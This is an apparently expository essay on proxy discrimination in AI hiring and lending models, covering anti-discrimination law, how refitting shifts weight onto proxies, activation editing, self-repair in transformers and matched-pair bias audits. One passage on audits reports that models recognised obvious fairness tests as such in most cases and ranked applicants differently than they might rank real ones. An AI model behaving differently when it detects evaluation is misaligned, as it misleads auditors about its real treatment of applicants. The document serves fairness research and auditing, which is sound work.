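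Weerts and colleagues read the cases as requiring a nearly deterministic link between a proxy and the protected attribute before using the proxy counts as direct discrimination. A penalty for having attended a women's college would probably qualify, since it could harm only women. A preference for colleges with few Black students would probably count as indirect discrimination, which an employer may be able to justify. In another form of direct discrimination, the attribute influences the decision-maker's reasoning, perhaps unconsciously. Weerts and colleagues leave this form aside because the courts have no test for it that would apply to a machine. A model that infers race and then acts on the inference looks more like this form.

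These accounts describe the law as of 2020 and 2024. In *Now You See Me Now You Don't* (November 2026), Sharma still described lending as generally subject to both American doctrines. He added that the law had not settled whether a company may use demographic data during development to correct a model's inputs.

### Why accurate models find proxies

Prince and Schwarcz use the term proxy discrimination only when a feature is useful *because* it correlates with a protected attribute. They imagine a life insurer whose program charges more to members of a Facebook group. The group campaigns for African Americans to have better access to tests for BRCA gene variants, which raise the risk of cancer. Membership is correlated with both race and genetic risk, but the program is probably using it as a proxy only for genetic risk. If so, adding applicants' genetic risk to the model should stop membership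 from predicting claims, whereas adding their race should make little difference.

Training favors any feature that reduces the model's errors. Suppose a company withholds an attribute that helps predict the outcome, and no other available variable captures the same information more directly. Anything that correlates with the attribute then becomes useful for prediction. Removing the obvious proxies pushes the model towards less obvious ones.

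More data can reduce or increase a model's use of proxies for an attribute. If sex predicts success in a job only because the job requires height, then once a model receives applicants' heights, inferring their sex no longer improves its predictions. But if the attribute predicts the outcome in its own right, as it will in hiring records where earlier managers favoured one group, more data mainly supplies better proxies.

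Amazon ran into this problem with an experimental program for scoring CVs. Salimi, Rodriguez and colleagues recount in *Capuchin* (2019) that Amazon trained it on ten years of recruiting data and found by 2015 that it favoured men. The company edited the program to make it neutral towards gender, but couldn't be sure it wasn't discriminating in some other way, and abandoned it in 2017.

### Refitting a score without the attribute

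The linear example shows how much a proxy can take over. The original score is

*score = 0.4A + 0.6C + 1.0E*

Suppose this is how past managers rated applicants, and an employer fits a new model to their ratings without giving it *A*. If the model kept the old weights on college and experience, its errors would follow *A*, and since college is correlated with *A*, the errors would be correlated with college too. Least-squares fitting raises the weights until no such correlation remains. The result is the same as replacing *A* with its best linear estimate from the other two variables:

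*Â = 0.22 + 0.44C + 0.22E*

*refitted score = 0.4Â + 0.6C + 1.0E = 0.09 + 0.78C + 1.09E*

Changing *A* from 0 to 1 raises *C* by 1 and *E* by 0.5, so the total effect is 0.78 + 0.54 = 1.32. The table compares this with a frozen model in which the term 0.4*A* is held constant.

| Score | Weight on college | Weight on experience | Total effect of *A* | Effect outside the experience route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
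| Original | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.50 | 1.00 |
| *A* neutralised, other weights frozen | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 0.60 |
| Refitted without *A* | 0.78 | 1.09 | 1.32 | 0.78 |

Neutralising *A* in a frozen model reduces the total effect by 0.4, and refitting restores more than half of that. With better proxies, *Â* would come closer to *A* and the total effect would approach its original 1.5. A frozen model can't compensate in this way because its weights don't change after the edit.

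The weight on experience has also grown, from 1.00 to 1.09, which adds about 0.04 to the effect of *A* through experience. A norm that permits every effect through experience would permit this increase, but it is still proxy discrimination by Prince and Schwarcz's definition, because experience gets the extra weight only as a substitute for the group.

Prince and Schwarcz recommend a remedy from the economists Pope and Sydnor. The company fits the model with the attribute included, so that the other features don't stand in for it, and then uses the attribute's population average for every applicant. In the example, this produces the same weights as the frozen model. Affine concept editing applies the same idea inside a network. The remedy doesn't remove the 0.6 that runs through college. It also requires the company to collect the attribute and find out how predictive it is, which might tempt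 some companies to use it.

Concept ablation fine-tuning instead hides the attribute during training and restores it afterwards. That did no harm in the earlier example, where the correct score depended only on experience. But if past managers favoured one group, their ratings contain a term like 0.4*A*, and a model trained with race hidden will tend to reproduce that term through college. An employer therefore needs to know whether its records are merely unbalanced or biased before choosing between the two methods.

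Evidence from real datasets supports this concern. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* (2025), Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues altered the training data for seven datasets, for example by removing members of the disadvantaged group or changing some of their favourable labels to unfavourable ones, then tested the resulting models on unaltered data. Underrepresentation mattered less than most researchers assume, while biased labels combined with proxies could do far more damage.

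### Two routes from a college to a decision

A network could produce the refitted score in two ways. One, the inference route, is to compute *Â*, an internal estimate of race, and then add 0.4*Â* to the score. The other, the bypass route, is to give college a weight of 0.78 and experience a weight of 1.09 without ever estimating race.

The two networks give every applicant the same score, so no test of their outputs on these inputs can tell them apart. A linear probe can't either, because if college and experience are both in the activations, the probe can combine them into *Â* whether or not the network does.

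Editing *Â* distinguishes the two networks. In the network that uses the inference route, fixing *Â* at its average of 0.5 lowers the total effect of *A* from 1.32 to 1.10. The network that uses only the bypass route has no *Â* to fix, so the effect stays at 1.32. Even in the first network, the edit doesn't change college's own weight of 0.6.

This assumes that the edited direction represents only race. A direction computed from real CVs would also include differences in college and experience, so editing along it would weaken the bypass route too and remove effects that the employer may want to keep. Karvonen and Marks used a direction computed from names, which avoids this problem, and the college preference that their edit removed probably operated mainly through the inference route.

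The distinction helps predict where editing activations will fail. Editing should work best on a general-purpose model that recognises race from many kinds of evidence and treats them all alike. It should work less well on a model fine-tuned on biased records, particularly if the employer hid race during fine-tuning, because the model will have learned to attach part of the bias to the proxies. It should also fail where the model learned to attach a value to the proxy itself during its original training. For example, a model may have learned from millions of documents that people who play polo become directors, and it can apply that association without estimating anyone's race or class.

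Prince and Schwarcz's check on the Facebook group suggests a way to test which route a model uses. Suppose the CV states the applicant's race. If the network uses the inference route, the college then adds no information about race, so the effect of one point of college prestige on the score should fall from 0.78 to 0.6. If the network uses the bypass route, the effect should stay at 0.78. The test is imperfect with language models, because mentioning race explicitly can make them more cautious in general.

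### Equal outcomes through hidden unequal treatment

A company can also use the attribute during training to make outcomes equal, then withhold it when the model makes decisions. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017) argue in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?* that this often hides unequal treatment by group, even though it seems to avoid it.

Suppose the other features *x* determine the attribute exactly, so that *z = g(x)* for some function *g*. Any rule *f(x, z)* that uses the attribute then has an equivalent that appears not to:

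*f̃(x) = f(x, g(x))*

This is the inference route with a perfect estimate. Lipton and colleagues see no reason for the law to trust *f̃* more than *f*.

If the features reveal the attribute only partly, the effects can be worse. In a simulation by Lipton and colleagues, an employer had hired purely on work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5. Women also tended to have longer hair, which had played no part in hiring. A standard method for equalising hiring rates, which made its decisions without using anyone's sex, favoured long hair. Hiring rates became nearly equal, but the method rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience and accepted some long-haired men it would otherwise have rejected.

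Lipton and colleagues saw the same thing with about 9,000 real applications to a master's programme in computer science. They simulated past bias by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. The other features predicted gender only slightly better than chance (0.59, where 0.5 is chance). Even so, the method for equalising admission rates turned 43 admissions into rejections, including those of five women whose other features looked more typical of men.

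*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) points out that such a method can equalise admissions by favouring applicants in subfields that more women have chosen, such as human-computer interaction, over those in subfields with more men, such as machine learning. Although meant to help women, the method would then disadvantage a woman who wants to study machine learning.

Lipton and colleagues prove that setting a separate threshold for each group gives the most accurate decisions for any required balance between the groups. It also keeps the ranking within each group, so no woman drops below other women because she resembles a man. But it uses the attribute openly, which the law may forbid. In the admissions data, the method without access to gender never raised the women's admission rate above 77.6% of the men's. Separate thresholds made the rates nearly equal, with less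 than a 1% loss of accuracy by comparison.

Edits trained directly on a language model's decisions, such as the one by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, could have a similar side effect. If the training objective rewards only balanced outcomes, the edit may produce them by changing how the model responds to hobbies or phrasing.

### Dialect

Dialect is a complex proxy that language models are especially well suited to detect, because it shows up in grammar, spelling and word choice. Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues showed in 2024 that language models assigned systematically worse outcomes to speakers of African American English based on dialect alone. Sharma cites this result alongside a 2026 study by Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, which found that this covert bias grows when a model compares texts in different dialects side by side. An employer who asks a model to rank cover letters may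 therefore get more biased results than one who has it score each letter separately.

The dialect results point in the opposite direction from the hiring studies, where names that suggested a Black applicant usually *raised* the chance of an interview. If dialect affected decisions only through the same internal estimate of race, it would probably help applicants too. The contrast therefore suggests that dialect also acts through a route that bypasses this estimate, perhaps an association with low education. The evidence is weak because the studies used different models and asked for different kinds of decisions, but it is a reason not to assume that an edit along a direction learned from names would also remove a penalty for dialect.

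Sharma suggests screening the text before the model reads it. A classifier would estimate how strongly the text reveals the writer's group, and a second program would rewrite the text where necessary, for example in standard English. He notes that researchers have done little to test whether such rewriting preserves its meaning. In hiring, rewriting would also mean judging applicants on sentences they didn't write.

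### A test and an adjustment for single features

Sharma works for Upstart, which runs an AI-based lending marketplace. Upstart funded his research and has patents pending on the methods, so it has a commercial interest in showing that lenders can keep useful proxies instead of deleting them.

His test looks for the most revealing value or range of a feature, where averages over the whole feature might hide it. It flags the feature if some range of values contains a share of group members of at least

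*T = Bπ / (1 − π + Bπ)*

Here *π* is the group's share of the population, and *B* is how many times more common those values must be among members than among everyone else. With *B* = 19 and a group that makes up 20% of the population, the threshold is 83%. The formula requires equally strong evidence for small and large groups, whereas a fixed threshold such as 95% would almost never flag a proxy for a small minority. In the census data, the test flags "husband" and "wife", which the average measure had obscured.

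Sharma then trains a second model to add a correction to each flagged feature, computed from the applicant's other features. On artificial data, this lowered the test's measure of proxy capacity by 35% to 72%. Where the proxy was highly predictive, the corrected feature kept 68% to 90% of the accuracy that would have been lost by deleting the feature. In Californian census data, the lowest levels of schooling counted as a proxy for membership of the census category "some other race" under a looser standard (*B* = 3). One version of the correction reduced that proxy capacity to nearly the level of random noise while keeping about half to three quarters of the benefit of including education.

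Sharma acknowledges that the method handles only simple proxies. Several features can each pass the test and still reveal the group in combination. The test also measures whether a feature could reveal the group, not whether the credit model uses it that way. The lender trains that model after the correction, and training can shift weight onto other features, as it did with college in the linear example. Passing the test is therefore weak evidence that the final decisions no longer depend on the group.

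### Proxies that carry legitimate information

In the linear example, experience is also correlated with the attribute. An employer who removed every feature that could act as a proxy would have to discard both experience and college, leaving almost nothing to judge applicants by.

Kilbertus and colleagues describe two ways to decide which paths from the attribute to the decision to allow, both of which require a person to classify variables. A sceptic forbids every path unless it passes through a variable judged acceptable, such as the choice of department at Berkeley. Someone more lenient allows every path unless it passes through a variable judged to be a proxy.

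Salimi and colleagues' method for repairing training data has the user choose the variables through which the attribute is allowed to affect the outcome. The program then adds or deletes records until the attribute has no influence by any other path. In one of their examples, a university hides applicants' gender but considers their hobbies, which gender can influence. The example allows gender to affect the outcome through department. The university would have to decide whether to allow hobbies too, and a music school might decide differently from a law school.

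Lenders have already made such choices about credit scores, which differ between demographic groups. Sharma reports that the industry has reviewed the scores and accepts them as inputs. He suggests using accepted features like these as reference points when setting *B*. This would make the test consistent with current practice, including any mistakes in it.

Prince and Schwarcz propose asking companies for a plausible causal explanation of the features that matter most to their models. If a life insurer's program analyses photographs, the insurer could explain that baggy eyes might indicate lack of sleep, which could shorten a person's life. It would have no comparable explanation for hairstyle. The requirement would rule out some arbitrary proxies, but it would not settle the case of college. Better teaching is a plausible explanation for the weight a model gives to college, but that weight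 may also reflect who was able to attend.

The right intervention depends on that judgment. An employer who wants a college's teaching to count, but not its racial make-up, should block the model's inference from college to race and leave the college in the CV. An employer who doesn't want college to count at all should delete it from the CV, avoid refitting the model to past decisions, and check whether other details, such as internships arranged by the college, still let it influence the result.

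## Why blocking one internal route may not block the effect

To keep a model from inferring a person's race from their college, an edit has to block that inference everywhere the model makes it. Language models can hold the same information in many places, so an edit that removes race or gender from one place may leave it in others.

### Many copies of one attribute

Each layer's attention has several heads, and each copies its own selection of information between tokens. On Maria Keller's CV, the activation at the token "Maria" stays available to the heads of every later layer, and several heads in different layers may copy her gender to the last token. The pronouns and the rowing club also indicate her gender, so heads can copy it from those tokens too. Because each layer adds its output to a running total, information can also pass around any single component unchanged.

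A probe on the last token can miss most traces of a concept that a model is supposed to suppress. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models* (2026), last-token probes found extra traces of such a concept only briefly, in early layers, while probes on the average over all tokens found them in nearly every layer.

### How later layers undo an edit

Martin was at 7 and Maria at 3 along the gender direction. Suppose affine concept editing moves both to 5, but only at the last token in layer 10. If a head in layer 12 then reads the first name, adding 2 for a man's name or subtracting 2 for a woman's, Martin returns to 7 and Maria to 3.

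Editing the gender component at every token at layer 10 may not block the effect. The component is then neutral at "Maria", but other components of the activation still identify the name, and a later MLP can recompute the gender from them.

Something similar seems to have happened in BERT when Elazar and colleagues erased part of speech from one layer and trained new probes on the layers after it. When they erased it from any of the first seven layers, later probes were only 6 to 13 percentage points less accurate than usual. When they hid the word itself, so that BERT had to rely on context, erasure at the second layer left later probes at 33% to 42% accuracy. The contrast suggests that BERT had been recomputing the part of speech from the word.

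Steering can fade in the same way. *Stories in Space* (2026) steered a model towards happiness at one layer, and probes showed that the effect disappeared within a few layers. Steering at eight neighbouring layers made the effect last to the output. *CircuitSteer* (2026) also steers several layers in succession, to stop later layers from compensating.

Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026), in *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, found that replacing an activation at a single layer can have little effect. They gave Llama ten examples of English words with Spanish translations, either correctly matched or shuffled. While the model read the shuffled version, they replaced the last token's activation with the one from the correct version. Replacing it at layer 8 and every later layer produced the right translation on all 64 prompts, because the final replacement fixes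 the output directly. Replacing it at layer 8 alone had almost no effect, and a similar test in Qwen gave under 2% of the full effect. The earlier tokens still held the shuffled examples, and later layers could read them again. Likewise, putting Martin's last-token activation into Maria's run at one layer might change nothing, even if gender decides the outcome.

Karvonen and Marks' edit covers every layer and token, so it resets the gender component each time a layer rebuilds it. But an attention head can detect "Maria" from other components of the activation and push the output directly towards "yes" or "no" without using the edited direction. Editing every layer also leaves the model fewer places to recover gender for a pronoun.

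The token where the information enters may be a good place to intervene. In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching* (2025), some attention heads attended especially to words for racial identity. Replacing the output of early MLP layers at those words made the heads attend to them significantly less.

### Backup heads

Researchers often test a component by ablating it, which means deleting its output or replacing it with an average. Other components then sometimes appear to take over, which is called self-repair.

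The best-studied case is in GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 144 attention heads. The model has to complete a sentence in which Mary and John go to the store and John gives a drink to someone. The correct answer is "Mary". Three "name mover" heads copy the right name to the output, and earlier work identified eight backup heads. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) found that deleting the three name movers reduced the model's margin for "Mary" over "John" only from 2.57 to 2.29, while the backups' direct contribution rose from 0.57 to 1.68. Deleting both groups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their separate effects.

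Deleting heads one at a time is a poor way to find these backups. Ranking heads by how much damage each deletion caused gave a score of 0.60, where 0.5 is chance and 1 means that every backup ranks above every other head. Gong and colleagues instead deleted the name movers first and measured how much the effect of deleting each remaining head grew, which gave a score of 0.94. When they started with other sets of three heads whose deletion disturbed the model about as much, the score was only 0.40, so the backups' response was specific to the loss of the name movers.

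They also deleted the name movers while holding the backups' outputs at their values from the intact model. The margin fell by a further 0.57, which is good evidence that the change in the backups had been compensating for the deletion.

Gong and colleagues prove that a completely dormant backup can look identical to an irrelevant component in every measurement of single components in the intact model, so a more sensitive test of the same kind would not find it. Their method must start from a list of the primary components, which an employer is unlikely to have for gender. It also worked less well outside this example. Across four kinds of mechanism, its ranking agreed with directly measured repair in 11 of 12 cases, but the average correlation was only 0.12.

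### Opposition already present in the intact model

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that some components counteract others all the time, rather than switching on when those others are deleted. Suppose one head adds 2 to every man's score, and a later neuron reads that output and subtracts half of it. Deleting the head also ends the neuron's subtraction, so a man's score falls by 1, not 2. The smaller drop looks as if something has compensated for the loss.

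*An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution* (2023) found that in a four-layer model, six of the eight heads in one layer together erased about 91% of an earlier head's output. When the researchers stopped these heads from reading that output, the erasure mostly stopped.

Ahmad and colleagues tested their account on four larger models that judged statements true or false. In each model, one or two "core" neurons carried just over half of the effect on the verdict. The researchers moved these neurons in steps from their value on a statement towards their value on its opposite. They measured each step as a dose:

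*λ = 2(m − v) / Δ*

Here *v* is the neuron's new value, *m* is the midpoint between its two natural values, and *Δ* is the opposite statement's value minus the original one. The dose is +1 in the intact model, 0 at the midpoint and −1 at the opposite value. If a later component switched on only after the signal had gone, its contribution to the verdict would stay flat and then jump. Instead, the contributions followed straight lines:

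*contribution = c + γλ*

Of the 81 later components tested, 68 had a slope *γ* reliably different from zero. In 52 the slope was negative, meaning the component counteracted the core. Lines fitted to the results at three doses also predicted the results at intermediate doses fairly well.

With *c* = 1 and *γ* = −1, a counterweight contributes nothing in the intact model and 1 at the midpoint, so a single deletion can't distinguish it from a dormant backup. In GPT-2's name task, seven of the ten heads the intervention could reach followed a line, and all seven were counterweights. That favours the newer counterweight account, though most of the evidence for it comes from true-or-false verdicts read at a single token.

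The dose scale also shows why deletion can mislead. With Martin at 7 and Maria at 3, the midpoint is 5. Setting the component to zero gives Martin a dose of −2.5, well beyond Maria's natural value, and gives Maria a dose of +2.5, which exaggerates her original signal. Affine concept editing gives both a dose of 0.

For an employer, where a component gets its information matters more than whether it switches on. A counterweight that reads only the edited signal can't distinguish Maria from Martin once that signal is the same for both, but one that also reads the first name can. Suppose a head adds 2 for men and another component, working from the name, subtracts 1. Blocking only the head turns an advantage of 1 for men into a disadvantage of 1. Ahmad and colleagues' lines needed different values of *c* for true and false statements, so the later components got some information by other routes.

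### Why the effects of components do not add

Suppose two heads, A and B, each output 1 for Martin and 0 for Maria. A later MLP adds the outputs but caps the total at 1, and the model offers an interview only if the result is 1.

| Heads left in place on Martin's CV | Sum | Result after the cap | Interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 2 | 1 | Yes |
| A only | 1 | 1 | Yes |
| B only | 1 | 1 | Yes |
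| Neither | 0 | 0 | No |

Removing either head alone doesn't change the decision, so each appears irrelevant when tested separately, but removing both reverses it. The separate effects are each 0 and the joint effect is 1, so the whole joint effect comes from an interaction between the heads.

Testing in the other direction, starting from Maria's CV, gives a different wrong total. Inserting Martin's value at A alone raises the result from 0 to 1, and so does inserting it at B alone. The separate effects now add up to 2, although the joint effect is still 1.

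Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that this problem affects activation patching in general. Activation patching replaces activations in one run with those from another. Replacing a component in a normal run measures its own effect plus its interaction with the rest of the model. Restoring it in an altered run measures its own effect without that interaction. For one of GPT-2's name mover heads, restoring the head raised the margin by 2.58, but replacing it lowered the margin by only 0.29. The head ranked first among all heads by one measure and twelfth by the other.

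Groups of heads also interact. Replacing all 144 heads lowered the margin by 3.68, less than the 4.75 from replacing only the 26 heads known to perform the task. The other 118 heads helped while those 26 were working, but shifted the output towards the wrong name when those 26 were replaced.

These measurements also only partly support the backup explanation. Three of the eight supposed backups had about the same effect with or without the name movers. Another's effect grew from 0.05 to 0.31, as expected of a backup. One went from harming the answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24, which fits a counterweight better. Vaidyanathan and colleagues replaced activations with those from other prompts, whereas Gong and colleagues deleted them, so some of the disagreement may come from the difference in method.

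Interactions tend to be smaller when two inputs produce similar activations, and they vanish if the later computation is linear over the relevant range. CVs that differ only in a name should therefore produce smaller interactions than CVs that differ in many ways. But interactions still occur for gender. On a gender-bias dataset, the rankings of GPT-2's attention heads from replacing and from restoring correlated at only 0.60, compared with 0.996 on a task about singular and plural verbs.

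### Tests on race and gender

Most of the detailed evidence on self-repair comes from small circuits for language tasks, such as completing a name. The direct tests on demographic attributes suggest that these attributes also often affect a model's output through several routes, but the tests don't establish that backup routes take over when one is blocked.

Ahsan, Sen Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Elucidating Mechanisms of Demographic Bias in LLMs for Healthcare*, had OLMo 7B write descriptions of patients with a given disease. For multiple sclerosis, 94% of the patients were women. The researchers then replaced one MLP's output at the name of the disease with its output for the word "Male" in a short sentence. This had no effect at normal strength, but at double strength every patient described was a man. For race, both early and middle layers mattered. Changing one layer worked less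 well than it had for gender, and changing several neighbouring layers together worked better. Race therefore seems to be more widely distributed in this model. The gender result shows that changing one layer can override the model's choice of gender, but it doesn't show that neutralising that layer would stop gender from having an effect.

Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, asked Mistral 7B to predict how demographic groups would answer survey questions. In one head, the distances between groups resembled the real differences in their opinions. Transplanting that head's output from one group's prompt to another's never reliably moved the answers towards the new group. Transplanting the outputs of all 32 heads in the same layer did so for groups defined by race and political ideology, and had 42% of the effect of changing the identity in the prompt. For the other five pairs of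 attributes, no result survived correction for multiple tests. Robbani notes that copies of the information in other layers could explain such failures. There was also little effect to detect, since changing the whole identity moved the predictions by less than 2% of their error.

Deleting supposed "bias heads" has done little to reduce bias. In *Locating Demographic Bias at the Attention-Head Level in CLIP's Vision Encoder* (2026), deleting four attention heads lowered an image model's gender bias only from 0.381 to 0.362, though deleting random heads had no effect. *Understanding and Mitigating Gender Bias in LLMs via Interpretable Neuron Editing* (2025) masked heads in Llama 7B and found that those with the most influence on gender bias were spread across all layers.

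*What Does a Bias Head Measure?* (Alam, 2026) tested Qwen and Llama models on questions such as whether men or women are more trustworthy. Deleting the selected sets of attention heads did not make the models choose a group less often. One deletion seemed to lower the rate by 12.7 points, but it also made 31% of the output impossible to classify. Other parts of the model could have taken over for the deleted heads. The study could also have selected the wrong heads, because the scores used to choose them depended mostly on the wording of the prompt.

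None of the three language-model studies by Ahsan, Robbani and Alam removed a component for race or gender and then searched for others that had become more important. It is therefore an open question whether hiring models have such backups.

### Checking that a forbidden path is closed

A drop in the gap after one edit is weak evidence that a path-specific effect is now zero. A stronger test is to neutralise several suspected components together and compare the result with the effects of neutralising each one separately. Testing every combination is impractical, since even GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of attention heads.

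In *Slaying the Hydra*, Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026) sample sets of components and hold some later ones at their original values so that these can't compensate for the blocked ones. They compare the problem to two children throwing rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock breaks it, but Billy's would have broken it a moment later, so stopping only Suzy doesn't save the bottle. If one also assumes that Billy misses, stopping her does save it. In GPT-2's name task, the backups scored 0.74 and the name movers 0.14 in the ordinary test. With later components held fixed, the name movers scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

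Holding components fixed helps to find routes, but it doesn't test the finished intervention. In a deployed model, every unedited component can respond to the edit, so the employer also has to measure the model's decisions with those components running freely.

The edits should also stay within the range of activations that real CVs produce, for example by using midpoints between matched applicants or values from the other applicant's run. In Shih and colleagues' tests, the steering vectors that worked were 26 and 77 times as large as the natural change, and shrinking them to natural size removed almost all their effect.

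The employer can then train new probes on the layers after the edit, at several tokens including the last. If gender is readable again, later layers may have undone the edit, or the model may be keeping the information to choose a pronoun. Neutralising gender there too would help distinguish these cases. If interview decisions change, gender was still affecting them. If only the pronouns change, the model probably uses the later copy for pronouns, as the employer intended, unless another backup compensated for its removal in the decision.

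## Which audits show remaining reliance

An employer can block every known route inside a model from gender to the interview decision and still miss an undiscovered one. Testing the decisions doesn't require knowing the routes. But each kind of test covers only some inputs, and some tests measure how a model could behave rather than how it does.

### Matched pairs

A matched-pair audit gives the model two copies of an application that differ only in a signal of the attribute, and compares the decisions. Suppose an employer submits 1,500 CVs twice, once under Martin's name and once under Maria's. The model approves 40 of them only as Martin's and 22 only as Maria's, and makes the same decision on both copies of the other 1,438. With *b* = 40, *c* = 22 and *n* = 1,500,

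*gap = (b − c) / n = 1.2 percentage points*

*standard error = √(b + c − (b − c)²/n) / n = 0.52 points*

The 95% interval for the gap therefore runs from about 0.2 to 2.2 points. McNemar's test, the usual significance test for paired decisions, uses only the 62 pairs that got different decisions. If the name made no difference on balance, each of these pairs would be as likely to favour Maria as Martin. The test statistic, (*b − c*)²/(*b + c*), is 5.2, which means chance alone would produce a split at least this uneven about 2% of the time (*p* ≈ 0.02).

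The employer can detect such a small gap only because both names were tested on the same CVs. If the approval rate were about 30% and the employer had put the two names on different sets of 1,500 CVs, the interval would run from about −2.1 to 4.5 points.

A positive result is strong evidence that the model uses the signal, because the CVs are ordinary inputs and nobody has altered the model's internals. It doesn't show which association with the name affected the result. "Maria" may also suggest a nationality or an age, so the employer needs to test many names for each group.

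Some of the 62 mismatches may also be noise, since any new name can flip a decision close to the cutoff. The employer can estimate how many by replacing Martin with Michael. If that also changes about 60 decisions, most of the mismatches have little to do with gender, though gender might still explain why they lean towards Martin.

More pairs make the estimate more precise. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* built four sets of candidates for each real job posting and crossed race with gender, which produced 48,048 gender pairs. With that many pairs, the formula above gives an uncertainty of about 0.2 points either way for GPT-3.5-turbo's gap of 1.92 points. The true uncertainty may be larger, because the eight pairs that share a posting are not fully independent.

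### What a null result covers

A nonsignificant result doesn't necessarily rule out a gap that matters. In the mortgage study by Tripathy and Buckmann, where mismatches split 12 to 10, the interval for the gap runs from about −0.5 to 0.7 points. In the invented audit, a true gap of 1 point would go undetected about half the time. To support a claim of no effect, the employer should state in advance the largest gap it would tolerate and check that the whole interval lies within that limit. If 4% of pairs get different decisions and the observed gap is zero, the employer needs about 6,100 pairs to get an interval of half a point either way.

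Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, took this approach with five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients, using names to signal race and gender. None of their 36 planned comparisons between groups remained significant after correction for multiple tests. In hiring, the shortlisting gap between Black and white names was −0.2 points (interval −0.5 to 0.2).

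They also checked how small a disparity their method could detect. When they planted a disparity of 0.50 in the rankings of patients, the analysis recovered 0.48. When they planted 0.10, it recovered 0.08, but the interval included zero. For hiring, additional data ruled out a ranking penalty of more than 0.052 positions, which is smaller than the 0.067 that an earlier study of charitable aid reported for one group. For loans and patients, the data could rule out only penalties above 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a penalty of 0.067 could still exist there.

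Even a precise null result applies only to the signals tested. These applications used names as the signal, so the result doesn't cover dialect, photographs or membership in a women's rowing club. The applications also came from just 12 basic profiles in each area.

The form of the question matters too. When Vohra and Ravikiran showed models four copies of one application under different names, or copies that differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, the models ranked them equal every time. They also asked the models an open question about what such a request was for. The models described it as a fairness or bias test 89% of the time, compared with 2% when the four applications also differed in quality. An obvious audit may therefore reveal little about how a model ranks real applicants, who rarely have identical careers.

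List order had at least as much influence as the names. Candidates listed first gained 0.11 positions. In standardised terms, this was about twice the largest demographic effect on the same outcome, although the difference wasn't significant. If an audit always lists Martin first, the advantage of being listed first can look like gender bias.

Comparing different applications can also create a misleading gap. In one part of the study, Black and white names appeared on different applications, and rewording the instructions seemed to change the racial gap by 0.32 points on the five-point rating scale. Comparing the same applications reduced the change to 0.01 points.

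*Can AI Judge You?* (2026), an audit of hiring models that used Indian names, found that results based on scores out of 100 can differ from results based on yes-or-no decisions. A small difference in scores changes decisions only for applicants near the cutoff, so a difference that looks negligible on average can matter if many applicants are close to it. The audit recommends validating the model and the decision rule together for each job.

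### Measuring sensitivity from the inside

Cyberey and colleagues designed their sensitivity audit to catch dependence that changing a few words might not reveal. They computed a gender vector from heavily gendered sentences, giving more weight to those the model associated strongly with women or men. They then scaled the vector so that strengths from −1 to 1 roughly covered the range of gender signal in such sentences.

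They then removed explicit gender from the loan applications and edited the activation *h* at every token of one layer:

*h′ = h − ρu + λv*

Here *u* is the gender direction with length 1, *v* is the same direction after scaling, and *ρ* is how far the activation lies from neutral text along that direction. Subtracting *ρu* moves every application's activation to the same neutral point along *u*, as affine concept editing does. The strength *λ* then moves the activation towards "male" or "female".

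Cyberey and colleagues ran each application at 11 strengths between −1 and 1 and fitted a straight line to the model's output. The slope is the sensitivity score. If the predicted chance of being a bad credit risk were 45% at −1, 40% at 0 and 35% at 1, the slope would be −5 percentage points per unit of strength.

The audit included tasks in credit scoring, university admissions and criminal trials. In the trials, the only evidence was a transcript of the defendant speaking either African American English or standard English. The table gives differences in percentage points for women relative to men or for Black people relative to white people.

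| Model and outcome | Matched pairs | Steering slope |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, bad credit risk (gender) | −0.7 | −5.1 |
| A finance model based on Llama 3, bad credit risk (gender) | 1.1 | −3.7 |
| Saul-7B, a legal model, conviction (race) | 2.9 | 19.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, conviction (race) | −1.4 | 3.2 |
| Llama 3.1 8B, admission (gender) | 0.05 | −0.2 |

The matched-pair figure for Saul-7B is about 2.5 points in the main text. On the admissions task, scores were mostly under 1 point on both tests, so steering does not produce a large score on every task.

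The size of a score can depend heavily on which vector is used. A second race vector, derived from texts people wrote as members of their own or another racial group, gave Saul-7B a conviction score of 4.6 instead of 19.7. The two vectors came from different layers and had different scales, which probably explains part of the disagreement. It also means 19.7 is not a reliable estimate of how much this model relies on race.

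The two text tests also disagreed with each other for Saul-7B. Calling the defendant Black instead of white lowered the model's conviction rate by 14.7 points, although African American English had raised it. In the other three models, both text tests showed lower conviction rates for Black defendants, while steering pointed to higher ones.

Cyberey and colleagues take the disagreement between text tests as a sign that such tests are unreliable. But the two texts are different inputs, and a model may be more cautious when race is mentioned explicitly. A court using such a model would need to know about both responses. For the three models, steering may have uncovered a dependence that neither text test triggered, or it may have measured an effect that doesn't occur on ordinary inputs.

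Steering can also miss an effect that a text test finds. In admissions, adding explicit race and gender to applications that already had first names produced a racial gap of 3.2 points in Qwen2.5 7B. The two steering vectors gave slopes of only 0.9 and 0.1.

### How convincing the validity tests are

To check whether the credit result reflected a real risk, Cyberey and colleagues added first names to the 1,000 loan applications without stating gender explicitly. They used American birth records to find the share of each name's bearers who are female. When they excluded only names with 40% to 60% female bearers, women's predicted risk in Llama 3.1 8B was 0.5 points lower than men's. Excluding names between 10% and 90% increased the difference to 1.3 points. With only the names at the two extremes, it was 4.3 points, close to the steering score of 5.1.

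The best evidence for the audit is that steering suggested a dependence on gender that changing the explicit gender word had barely detected, and a test on ordinary text then found it. In the finance model, changing names also favoured the same gender as steering did, whereas changing the explicit word had favoured the other.

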